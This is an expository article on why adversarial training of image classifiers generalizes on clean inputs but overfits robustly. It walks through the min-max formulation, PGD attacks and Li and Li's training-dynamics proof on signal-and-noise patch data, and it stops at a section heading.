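# How Adversarial Training Memorizes Its Perturbed Training Points: Proofs from Training Dynamics

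## Adversarial training and the gap it leaves

Adversarial training trains a neural network to give the right answer even when someone has tampered slightly with its input. Without it, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a few well-chosen changes to its pixels, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such inputs as a single optimization problem, and most later work starts from their formulation.

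The formulation must limit the attacker, who could otherwise replace an image of a cat with one of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation radius $\delta$, the largest change allowed, measured in some norm. An $\ell_\infty$ radius caps the change to each pixel value. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255, the standard choice for small photographs, lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. An $\ell_2$ radius caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

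### The min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network to make its average loss on the training examples small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training replaces every training input $X_i$, with label $y_i$, by the worst version of it that the attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\xi\|\le\delta} L(\theta,\, X_i+\xi,\, y_i)$$

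The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\xi$ that most increases the loss with the network fixed. Training then does the outer minimization, updating the weights to reduce the loss with those perturbations fixed.

Mądry and colleagues stated the problem with an average over the whole data distribution. A value near zero is then a security guarantee, because almost no input has an allowed perturbation that fools the network. Nobody can train on the whole distribution, so in practice people use the finite sum above, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) do in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. A small value of that sum gives the same guarantee, but only for the $N$ training inputs.

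For a deep network the inner maximum has no formula, so training approximates it, nearly always with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the limit. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius one step reads

$$\xi^{(s+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\delta,\,\delta]}\Big(\xi^{(s)} + a\cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_X L(\theta,\, X+\xi^{(s)},\, y)\Big)$$

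where $a$ is the step size. Rice and colleagues start from a random perturbation and take ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. (An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step.) The weights then move one gradient step to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and for the next batch of images the attack runs afresh against the updated network. The perturbed training set therefore keeps changing as the network does.

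PGD may miss the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is good evidence for this but not a proof. An image may still have a harmful perturbation that PGD fails to find, so robust error rates measured with PGD are lower bounds on the true rates.

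### Three error rates

The theory deals with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a network whose output $f(X)$ is a single number with the predicted label as its sign. The product $y f(X)$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that inputs and labels come from, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Three error rates matter:

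- **Clean test error**, the share of new, unperturbed inputs that the network gets wrong: $\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{1}\{y f(X)\le 0\}$
- **Robust training error**, the share of training inputs that some allowed perturbation makes it get wrong: $\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{\|\xi\|\le\delta}\mathbb{1}\{y_i f(X_i+\xi)\le 0\}$
- **Robust test error**, the same share for new inputs: $\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\max_{\|\xi\|\le\delta}\mathbb{1}\{y f(X+\xi)\le 0\}$

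Accuracy is one minus error in each case. Robust test error is never lower than clean test error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The difference between robust test error and robust training error is the robust generalization gap.

The puzzle shows up on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained a large convolutional network on it with perturbations of radius 8/255. The loss on attacked training images kept falling until the end of training, but the final network misclassified 51.4% of attacked test images, compared with 13.4% of clean ones.

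Neither ordinary overfitting nor a trade-off between robustness and accuracy explains why robust accuracy is so much lower on new images than on training images. If the network had simply learned its training set at the expense of everything else, its clean test accuracy should have suffered badly too. There is evidence for the trade-off. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared published robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a related design and found the robust models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images on average. But a loss of clean accuracy does not explain the gap in robust accuracy between training and new images.

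The gap has narrowed, at least for the best models. In Bunzel's comparison of 98 CIFAR-10 models at radius 8/255, the average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under a combination of attacks stronger than PGD alone. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, still a gap of about 18 points.

Li and Li (2023), in *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, named the combination "clean generalization and robust overfitting", or CGRO. Their formal definition has three conditions:

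$$\text{clean test error}=o(1),\qquad \text{robust training error}=o(1),\qquad \text{robust test error}=\Omega(1)$$

As the dimension of the data grows, a quantity that is $o(1)$ shrinks to zero, while one that is $\Omega(1)$ stays above some fixed positive number. The definition is an idealization, since a clean error of 13.4% is not close to zero, but it is exact enough to use in a proof. It also differs slightly from what Rice and colleagues meant when they coined "robust overfitting". They were describing how robust test error reaches a low point partway through training and then rises, whereas CGRO describes the state at the end of training, regardless of how the error changed along the way.

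### Why a proof has to follow training

A classifier that meets the CGRO definition is easy to construct. Suppose inputs of opposite classes always lie more than $2\delta$ apart, and some classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ is perfect on clean inputs but easy to attack. Li and Li draw a ball of radius $\delta$ around every training input. Their classifier outputs the label of the training input at the centre inside each ball, and the output of $f_{\text{clean}}$ everywhere else. It is right on clean inputs, and no allowed perturbation can move a training input out of its ball, but new inputs are as easy to attack as before.

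Li and Li (2025) show in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, the final version of their paper, that a network that already classifies clean inputs needs only about $ND$ extra parameters to memorize $N$ training points in this robust way, where $D$ is the input dimension. In the worst case, a network that is robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$.

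This makes it plausible that training ends in CGRO, but does not show it. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct infinitely many large networks that have almost no adversarial training error and still resist attack on new inputs, provided that the classes are well separated and the data and the perturbation level meet certain conditions. Both these networks and CGRO networks fit the attacked training set, so we cannot tell from parameter counts which kind gradient descent will find.

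A more basic reason to look at training is that the robust generalization gap must arise there. A network with random weights has no such gap. Its weights were set without reference to the training set, so under attack it does equally badly on training inputs and new ones.

One line of theory already puts the steps into the mathematics. It measures algorithmic stability, meaning how far the learned weights would move if one training example were swapped for another. For losses that are convex in the weights, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bound the expected gap between robust test loss and robust training loss after $T$ steps by

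$$\Big(2 L_\theta L_x\,\delta + \frac{2L_\theta^2}{N}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, $L_\theta$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and $L_x$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the input. The bound is zero before training and rises with every step. More data shrinks the second term in the bracket but not the first, which exists only because of the attacker. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) proves a bound of the same shape for several machines that train together. In its logistic regression experiments, the measured gap grows with both the radius and the number of steps.

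These bounds fit the argument about random weights, but they leave most of the puzzle unexplained. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. An upper bound on the gap also holds when there is no gap, so it cannot prove that one appears. Nor does it identify what the network has learned from its training points or explain why clean accuracy is preserved.

### What a feature-learning analysis tracks

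To answer those questions, a proof has to describe the weights themselves. Much of the older theory of robustness did not do this. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), it relied on linear models or on the "lazy" regime, in which the weights of a very wide network barely leave their random starting values and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Later work found the lazy regime insufficient to explain robustness, and theorists turned to feature learning.

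A feature-learning analysis starts from artificial data in which the researcher knows exactly what carries the label. In Li and Li's version, each input is a row of patches. One is the signal patch $\alpha y w^*$, where $y$ is the label, $\alpha$ is the signal strength, and the fixed unit vector $w^*$ is the true feature. The other patches hold random noise unrelated to the label. In an image of a cat, the signal patch might be the whiskers and the noise patches the blurred background.

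The network consists of filters, which are weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_m$. Each filter takes its inner product with every patch, and the network raises these responses to a power $q$ and adds them up. The analysis then follows two sets of numbers through training. The signal component $u_r=\langle w_r, w^*\rangle$ measures how strongly filter $r$ responds to the true feature. The noise component $v_{i,j,r}=y_i\langle w_r, X_i[j]\rangle$ measures how strongly it responds to noise patch $j$ of training input $i$, counted as positive when the response favours the correct label. Write $U$ for the sum of $u_r^q$ over the filters, and $V_i$ for the sum of $v_{i,j,r}^q$ over the filters and the noise patches of input $i$. In the case that Li and Li work through, $q=3$, the margin on a clean training input is

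$$y_i f(X_i) = \alpha^3 U + V_i$$

An attack that shortens the signal patch as far as the radius allows leaves a fraction $1-\delta/\alpha$ of it, and the margin becomes

$$y_i f(X_i^{\text{adv}}) = \alpha^3\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\Big)^3 U + V_i$$

A network can therefore classify a training input correctly by responding either to the true feature, which makes $U$ large, or to the noise in that particular input, which makes $V_i$ large. Responding to the feature works well on clean data but poorly under a strong attack, because the signal term is cubic. If the attacker scales the signal patch down to a tenth, the signal term falls to a thousandth. The attack doesn't affect the noise term, but responding to that noise is useless on new inputs, because their noise is independent of the training data and contributes almost nothing to the margin.

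Each gradient descent step changes $u_r$ and $v_{i,j,r}$ by amounts that depend on their current values, so one can work out which grows first and what makes it stop growing.

Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, of Peking University and Carnegie Mellon University, did this calculation for adversarial training. A two-layer network first learns part of the true feature, enough to classify new clean inputs correctly. It then fits each perturbed training input by memorizing the noise specific to that input. New inputs do not share that noise, so attacks on them still succeed.

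The two researchers first posted the result in 2023. They presented a revision, *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The 2023 paper contained the training proof for a narrower network.

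## The data, network and attacker in the proof

Li and Li can follow the weights step by step only if every step has a formula, so they simplify the data, the network and the attack. Most of these simplifications only shorten the algebra, but the one for the attacker affects what the theorem means.

### Signal and noise patches

An input $X$ consists of $P$ patches $X[1],\dots,X[P]$. Each patch is a vector of $d$ numbers, so the whole input has dimension $D=Pd$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and exactly one patch carries it:

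$$X[j]=\begin{cases}\alpha\, y\, w^* & \text{if } j=\mathrm{signal}(X)\\[2pt] \text{a draw from } \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma^2(\mathbf{I}_d-w^*w^{*\top})\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{signal}(X)$ is the position of the signal patch, which may differ between inputs. The other patches hold Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction orthogonal to $w^*$ and no noise along $w^*$. An update from a noise patch therefore can't change how a filter responds to the true feature. With ordinary Gaussian noise, every noise patch would cause a small random change in the filter's signal component, and the proof would have to bound all those changes.

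In high dimensions, nearly every such noise patch has length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. The inner product of two independent patches is only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, compared with a squared length of $\sigma^2 d$, so the patches are almost orthogonal. This makes memorization possible, because a filter can come to respond strongly to the noise in one training input while its responses to all the others barely change.

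Li and Li defend the patch structure as a simplified description of a photograph, and their companion paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), gives the argument in more detail. When filters are small, features that people recognize easily, such as a cat's ears, fill only a few patches, and most of the others look like random noise. Li and Li add that the model could have several signal patches, though the analysis would be much messier. The model also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the label, which is a stronger idealization. In real photographs the background is often correlated with the class, as water is with ships, so a network that learns the background learns something that partly carries over to new images.

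### The network

The network has two layers. The first applies $m$ pairs of filters to every patch and passes each response through the activation $\phi(z)=\max(z,0)^q$. The second adds up the results, counting one filter of each pair as positive and the other as negative:

$$f_W(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\Big[a_r^+\,\phi\big(\langle w_r^+,X[j]\rangle\big)-a_r^-\,\phi\big(\langle w_r^-,X[j]\rangle\big)\Big]$$

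Li and Li fix the second-layer weights $a_r^+$ and $a_r^-$ at ½, take $q$ to be odd, and tie the two filters of each pair together as exact opposites, $w_r^+=-w_r^-=w_r$. If a patch produces the response $z$ in one filter, it produces $-z$ in the other. One of the two activations is always zero, and the pair contributes $\tfrac12[\phi(z)-\phi(-z)]=\tfrac12 z^q$ whatever the sign of $z$. The whole network reduces to

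$$f_W(X)=\frac12\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\langle w_r,X[j]\rangle^q$$

The network applies every filter to every patch and adds up the results, so the position of the signal patch doesn't affect the output, and the output splits into a signal part and a noise part. Because the second layer is fixed, the proof has to track only one set of weights.

Besides simplifying the analysis, the power $q$ keeps the model from being linear. With $q=1$, all the filters would collapse into a single linear one, and Li and Li point out that adversarially trained linear models can generalize robustly in some settings, so a linear model would not explain the failure. A higher power also makes filters that already respond to a patch change fastest, since the gradient of $z^q$ is proportional to $z^{q-1}$, and it removes the kink at zero of the ordinary activation $\max(z,0)$.

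Tying the filters makes the two classes mirror images of each other, because negating the input negates the output. It also keeps $z^{q-1}$ from being negative, so an update never reduces how strongly a filter's response to the true feature supports the correct label. But the tie is an assumption about training that ordinary gradient descent would not preserve. The activation $\max(z,0)^q$ has zero gradient when its input is negative, so the two filters of a pair would learn from different patches and the tie would break. Li and Li state that their results extend to untied filters and to even $q$, but they write out the proof only for the tied network with $q=3$.

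The number of filters is proportional to the number of training inputs $N$. Each filter has $d$ weights, so the network has on the order of $Nd$ weights, close to the $ND$ extra parameters that Li and Li found sufficient for memorizing a training set robustly.

### The loss and the attacker

For a single input the loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf(X)})$. It falls as the margin rises but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margins up, more and more weakly. The training objective mixes the loss on clean inputs with the loss on attacked ones:

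$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,L(W;X_i,y_i)+\lambda\, L(W;X_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ would give the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but the proof covers only $\lambda<1$ because the growth of the signal components depends on the clean term. Each gradient descent step uses all $N$ inputs, whereas in practice people train on random batches. Without random batches, the initial weights and the data determine the rest of training.

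Unlike real attackers, Li and Li's training attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. Within an $\ell_2$ radius $\delta$, it can turn $\alpha y w^*$ into $(\alpha+s)\,y w^*$ for any $s$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

The inner maximization, which normally takes many steps of PGD, now has an exact solution. Filter $r$ responds to the changed signal patch with $(\alpha+s)\,y u_r$. Raising this to the odd power $q$ and multiplying by the label cancels $y$, which leaves $(\alpha+s)^q u_r^q$. Summed over the filters, the signal patch adds $(\alpha+s)^qU$ to the margin. If $U$ is positive, the attacker does the most damage by shortening the patch as far as it can, with $s=-\delta$. For a general odd power $q$, the two margins given earlier for $q=3$ become

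$$yf(X)=\alpha^q U+V,\qquad yf(X^{\text{adv}})=(\alpha-\delta)^q U+V$$

where $V$ is the noise sum for the input in question. These formulas leave out the factor ½ in the network's output, as Li and Li's appendix does. It changes no classification. The appendix also writes $\gamma$ for $\delta/\alpha$, so $(\alpha-\delta)^q$ appears there as $\alpha^q(1-\gamma)^q$.

Once $U$ is positive, the attack is the same for every input and at every step. Adversarial training in this model amounts to ordinary training on two copies of the data with identical noise, one with the full signal and one with a much weaker signal.

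At the random start $U$ may be negative, in which case the most harmful change would lengthen the signal patch. The appendix uses the shortened patch throughout. This does not seriously weaken the argument, since a longer patch would only make the network learn the feature faster. The shortcut comes from the 2023 version, where the attack did not depend on the trained network. It shortened the signal patch by a fixed fraction, which is the right attack on a linear classifier that uses only $w^*$. Li and Li argued that such attacks would transfer, because a network with fairly good clean accuracy has a decision boundary close to that of the linear classifier.

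The proof restricts the attacker to perturbations along $w^*$ because this simplifies the analysis of training. Lee and Chung keep the same restriction in their later study of distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions.

### The parameter regime and a running example

The theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows, so Li and Li state their assumptions as rates of growth. In the table below, $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ means some fixed power of $d$, and $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ means some fixed power of $\log d$, which grows more slowly than any power of $d$. The last column gives an example with the logarithmic factors set to 1.

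| Quantity | Assumption in the proof | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Patch dimension $d$ | grows | 10,000 |
| Noise scale $\sigma$ | of order $d^{-c_p}$ | 0.05 |
| Length of a noise patch, about $\sigma\sqrt d$ | smaller than $\alpha$ | 5 |
| Signal strength $\alpha$ | of order $d^{c_\alpha}$, with $c_\alpha+c_p>\tfrac12$ | 10 |
| Training inputs $N$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ | 50 |
| Activation power $q$ | odd | 3 |
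| Noise patches per input, $P-1$ | at most $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ | 1 |
| Perturbation radius $\delta$ | $\alpha\Big(1-\dfrac{1}{\sqrt d\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\Big)$ | 9.9 |
| Remaining signal fraction $1-\delta/\alpha$ | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt d\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}$ | 0.01 |

The initial weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\mathrm{polylog}(d)/\sqrt d$, or about 0.01 in the running example. Before training, a typical filter's response is about 0.1 in size to the signal patch and about 0.05 to a noise patch. The cubes of these values are far smaller, so the network's initial output is close to zero for any input.

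Li and Li stress that only the relationships between the rates matter, so the exact values are not unique. One relationship is $c_\alpha+c_p>\tfrac12$, which makes the signal patch longer than a noise patch by a factor that grows with $d$. If the signal were much weaker than the noise, the network would not even learn to classify clean inputs, as earlier work on similar data had shown.

The relationship between $\delta$ and $\alpha$ also matters. It lets the attacker shrink the signal to about $1/\sqrt d$ of its original size, but not reverse it. A fresh noise patch has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, but only about $\sigma$ of that length lies along any direction chosen in advance, which is the same fraction. The attack must therefore cut the signal to roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of its size before the random noise in a new input can have a comparable effect.

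An attack that removes 99% of the feature is much harsher than the usual benchmark, in which a change of 8/255 per pixel leaves a photograph of a cat recognizable to people. The model therefore fits real images better if $w^*$ represents a faint pattern that a network relies on and a small perturbation can almost cancel than if it represents an obvious feature such as the cat's whiskers.

### What the restriction removes

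Suppose that after training, both terms of the clean margin equal 1 for some training input in the running example, so that $\alpha^3U=1$ and $V=1$. The restricted attacker multiplies the first term by $0.01^3$, or one millionth, and leaves the second unchanged. The margin falls from 2 to just above 1, so the network still classifies the input correctly.

An attacker who could also change the noise patch would do far better. That patch has length 5, well within the attack radius of 9.9. The attacker could push it 9 units backwards, which turns it into $-0.8$ times itself and changes the noise term from 1 to $-0.51$. The attacker could still cut the signal patch by 4.1, because $\sqrt{9^2+4.1^2}\approx 9.9$. The signal term would drop to about 0.21 and the margin to $-0.3$, so the network would misclassify the memorized input.

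The restriction therefore narrows the theorem's claim about robust training error. The definition of CGRO covers every perturbation within the radius, but Li and Li prove that this error is low only against changes to the signal patch. The restriction does not weaken the result for new inputs, because if the restricted attacker already fools the network, an attacker with more freedom can fool it too.

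A simulation by Li and Li gives a little evidence that memorization can withstand a broader attack. With $d=100$, 20 training inputs and $\alpha=\delta=10$, the trained network still classified every training input correctly under a standard PGD attack. The noise patches had a length of about 10, equal to the radius, so just erasing one would have taken the largest perturbation the attacker was allowed. The simulation gives little evidence about the running example, where a noise patch is only half as long as the radius.

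Together with $\delta<\alpha$, the restriction also guarantees that a robust classifier exists, an advantage that Li and Li do not mention. Against the restricted attacker, a network that responds only to the true feature keeps a positive margin of $(\alpha-\delta)^qU$, so if training fails to find a robust solution, the reason is not that none exists. Li and Li write that $\delta<\alpha$ keeps the two classes far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. This is true of opposite-class inputs whose signal patches share a position, since they lie at least $2\alpha$ apart. But in the running example, a positive input with its signal in the first patch and a negative input with its signal in the second are about $\sqrt{100+25+100+25}\approx 15.8$ apart, which is less than $2\delta=19.8$. An unrestricted attacker could turn both into the same input, and no classifier could then get both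 right.

### The cost of fitting the attacked inputs

With the numbers of the running example, the two margins are

$$yf(X)=1000\,U+V,\qquad yf(X^{\text{adv}})=0.001\,U+V$$

A single filter can produce a margin of 1 on clean inputs with a signal component of 0.1, since $1000\times0.1^3=1$. To reach the same margin on attacked inputs through the feature alone, it would need a signal component of 10, a hundred times larger.

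Memorizing the noise takes a much shorter filter. A noise patch has length 5, so a filter needs a length of only 0.2 along that patch to produce a response of 1. The filter must do this for all 50 training inputs, but their noise patches are nearly orthogonal, so the required lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem to about $0.2\sqrt{50}\approx1.4$. A filter of length 1.4 can protect the whole training set against the restricted attacker by memorizing noise, while a filter that relies on the true feature needs a length of 10.

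## How the network learns the true feature and why it stops

In the running example, gradient descent raises the largest signal component to about 0.1 and then almost stops increasing it. That is enough to classify clean inputs correctly, but not attacked ones. The same update rule explains both the growth and the slowdown.

The rule contains a weight for each training input, equal to the steepness of the logistic loss at that input's margin $z$:

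$$\psi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so an input the network already classifies with a large margin has almost no effect on the next step.

Take $q=3$, the case for which Li and Li write out the proof. Through patch $j$, filter $r$ adds $y_i\langle w_r,X_i[j]\rangle^3$ to the margin of input $i$, and the gradient of this term is $3y_i\langle w_r,X_i[j]\rangle^2X_i[j]$. On the signal patch the filter's response is $\alpha y_iu_r$ and the patch itself is $\alpha y_iw^*$, so the gradient becomes

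$$3\,y_i\,(\alpha y_iu_r)^2\,\alpha y_iw^*=3\alpha^3u_r^2\,w^*$$

The labels cancel, so all $N$ training inputs push the filter in the same direction. For an attacked copy, $\alpha-\delta$ replaces $\alpha$. The noise patches are orthogonal to $w^*$ and drop out when we project the gradient onto it. One step of size $\eta$ then gives

$$u_r^{(t+1)}=u_r^{(t)}+\frac{3\eta}{N}\big(u_r^{(t)}\big)^2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\alpha^3\,\psi\big(\alpha^3U+V_i\big)+\lambda\,(\alpha-\delta)^3\,\psi\big((\alpha-\delta)^3U+V_i\big)\Big]$$

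The right-hand side is never negative, so no signal component falls during training. If a filter's component starts negative, it rises towards zero, slowing as it gets closer, and never crosses zero if the steps are small. About half the filters start this way, so they play no part in learning the feature.

### Growth from the random start

At the start all margins are close to zero and every $\psi$ is about ½. The rule shortens to

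$$u^{(t+1)}\approx u^{(t)}+K\big(u^{(t)}\big)^2,\qquad K=\tfrac32\,\eta\,\big[(1-\lambda)\alpha^3+\lambda(\alpha-\delta)^3\big]$$

With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the bracket in the running example is $500+0.0005$. The attacked copies supply one millionth of the growth.

Because the increase is proportional to $u^2$, a filter with twice the signal component gains four times as much per step. For small steps the rule behaves like the differential equation $du/dt=Ku^2$, whose solution is

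$$\frac{1}{u(t)}=\frac{1}{u(0)}-Kt$$

The reciprocal of $u$ falls at a constant rate, so $u$ stays small for a long time and then grows rapidly at about $t=1/(Ku(0))$. Small initial differences between filters therefore become large. Suppose the network in the running example has 50 filters. With initial weights of standard deviation 0.01, the largest signal component will typically be about 0.0225 and the second largest about 0.0185. The table shows these two filters and one that starts at 0.01, with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which give $K=0.75$.

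| Step | Best start | Second best | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0185 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| 46 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.015 |

By step 46 the leading filter adds about 1 to the clean margin. The second adds 0.13 and the third adds less than 0.004, because these contributions scale with the cube of $u$.

Theorists call this a lottery because the random initial weights decide the winner. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves a version in which two features of the same class compete. If one feature has a large enough head start, adjusted for each feature's strength in the data, the network learns that feature and the other stays near its initial level. Li and Li's model has a single feature, so the filters compete to represent it.

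Their Lemma 5.11 puts the growth into a lower bound. Write $u^{(t)}$ without a subscript for the largest signal component at step $t$. Then

$$u^{(t+1)}\ \ge\ u^{(t)}+\Theta(\eta\alpha^q)\,\big(u^{(t)}\big)^{q-1}\,\psi\big(\alpha^q U^{(t)}\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". To get this from the update rule, Li and Li discard the attacked copies, which can only help, and drop the noise terms $V_i$ from inside $\psi$. They justify the second step by induction: they assume that the signal and noise components have stayed within certain limits so far, and later show that the limits still hold after the next step.

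### How long the growth takes

To turn the lower bound into a number of steps, Li and Li use a lemma known as the tensor power method, which they take from Allen-Zhu and Li. The name comes from an algorithm that finds a component of a tensor by applying the tensor to a vector again and again, with the same accelerating growth. The lemma concerns any positive sequence that satisfies

$$z^{(t)}+a\big(z^{(t)}\big)^2\ \le\ z^{(t+1)}\ \le\ z^{(t)}+A\big(z^{(t)}\big)^2$$

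and states that the sequence has passed a target $v$ after at most

$$\frac{3}{a\,z^{(0)}}+\frac{8A}{a}\left\lceil\log_2\frac{v}{z^{(0)}}\right\rceil$$

steps. The idea is to count doublings. While the sequence lies between $z$ and $2z$, it gains at least $az^2$ per step, so the doubling takes at most about $1/(az)$ steps. The next one takes half as long, the one after that a quarter, and the total comes to about twice the length of the first. The logarithmic term covers rounding, since even the fastest doubling takes at least one whole step.

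The first term does not depend on the target. Growing away from the starting value takes nearly all the time, so reaching $100/\alpha$ would take hardly longer than reaching $1/\alpha$ if growth continued at the same rate.

For the signal, the starting value is of order $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation of the initial weights, the target is of order $1/\alpha$, and $a$ is of order $(1-\lambda)\eta\alpha^3$. This gives

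$$T_0=\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\,\alpha^3\,\sigma_0}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula ignores powers of $\log d$. In the running example the expression equals $0.1/\eta$, or 100 steps at $\eta=0.001$, about twice the 46 steps in the table.

Li and Li's formula for $T_0$ omits the factor $1-\lambda$, which appears in the growth rate they use in the lemma. For a fixed $\lambda$ such as 0.9, this changes $T_0$ only by a constant factor. But their assumptions let $\lambda$ come arbitrarily close to 1 as $d$ grows, and then the omission can change $T_0$ by more than a constant factor. Their main text also gives $T_0$ for a general power $q$ as $1/(\eta\alpha^q\sigma_0)$. This is correct for $q=3$, but growth from a small start is slower for higher powers, and the same argument gives $1/(\eta\alpha^q\sigma_0^{q-2})$.

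### Why growth stalls near 1/α

When the leading filter reaches $u=1/\alpha$, the signal adds $\alpha^3u^3=1$ to every clean margin. Further growth raises the margins and shrinks $\psi$ exponentially, so the clean copies soon contribute almost nothing to the filter's growth.

The network is still far from fitting the attacked copies. Their signal term is $(\alpha-\delta)^3u^3$, which is $10^{-6}$ in the running example, and their $\psi$ is about ½. But their gradient along $w^*$ contains the same small factor $(1-\delta/\alpha)^3$. At $u=0.1$, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the clean copies still raise $u$ by about $4\eta$ per step, while the attacked copies raise it by less than $10^{-5}\eta$.

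On its own, this tiny push from the attacked copies would eventually make the network robust, taking the signal component from 0.1 to 10 in about $13{,}000/\eta$ steps. But the network memorizes the noise much sooner. A filter's response to a noise patch grows by the same kind of rule, except that the patch's length $\sigma\sqrt d$ takes the place of $\alpha$ and only one of the $N$ training inputs supplies the push. The attack does not shrink the noise patches, so the attacked copies keep up this push after the clean copies have almost stopped contributing. Memorization therefore takes on the order of $N/(\eta(\sigma\sqrt d)^3\sigma_0)$ steps, or $40/\eta$ in the running example. Once the network has done that, the attacked copies also have large margins and their push stops, having added less than 0.001 to $u$.

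Lemma 5.12 expresses this as an upper bound. Write $\bar\psi_s$ for the average of $\psi$ over the attacked copies at step $s$. For every step $t$ from $T_0$ to the end of training,

$$u^{(t)}\ \le\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)+\tilde O\big(\eta(\alpha-\delta)^q\big)\sum_{s=T_0}^{t-1}\bar\psi_s$$

The first term is the level the clean copies can support. The second sums all the pushes from the attacked copies, and it barely grows once the noise terms $V_i$ are large.

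Together the two lemmas show that $U=\Theta(\alpha^{-q})$ at the end of training, which the theorem calls partial learning of the true feature. The winning filter responds to the right feature with the right sign, but the learning is partial because the filter's signal component is only about $1/\alpha$. A robust network would need about $1/(\alpha-\delta)$, which in the proof's parameter regime is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$ times a power of $\log d$. In the running example $U$ is about 0.001, which adds 1 to the clean margin and one millionth to the attacked margin.

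Whether a signal component of $1/\alpha$ counts as partial learning depends on how much of the signal the attack removes. Lee and Chung, who study a similar network, prove that the signal component reaches at least this order and describe the feature as learned. They assume an attack radius that does not erase the signal. If the attack leaves half of the signal, for example, a component of order $1/\alpha$ still gives a substantial attacked margin.

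The stall also depends on the training algorithm. Li and Li's argument closely follows an earlier proof about ordinary training in Jelassi and Li (2022), *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*. In Jelassi and Li's model, most inputs have a strong signal of length $\alpha$, and a few have a weak signal of length $\beta$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ times a power of $\log d$. Plain gradient descent learns the feature up to $1/\alpha$ and then memorizes the noise in the weak inputs. These weak inputs correspond to the attacked copies in Li and Li's model, where the ratio between the two signal lengths is of the same order.

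Jelassi and Li also prove that gradient descent with momentum, which updates the weights with a running average of past gradients, does not stall there. The average still contains the large early gradients along $w^*$, which raise the signal component to at least order $1/\beta$ before the noise components grow. Momentum might therefore also help adversarial training past the stall, but their theorem does not cover this case, because in adversarial training every input has a strong and a weak copy with the same noise. Their proof also needs a momentum factor of $1-\mathrm{polylog}(d)/d$. With the logarithms set to 1, this is 0.9999 in the running example, much closer to 1 than the 0.9 they use in their simulation.

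### The share of clean inputs in the loss

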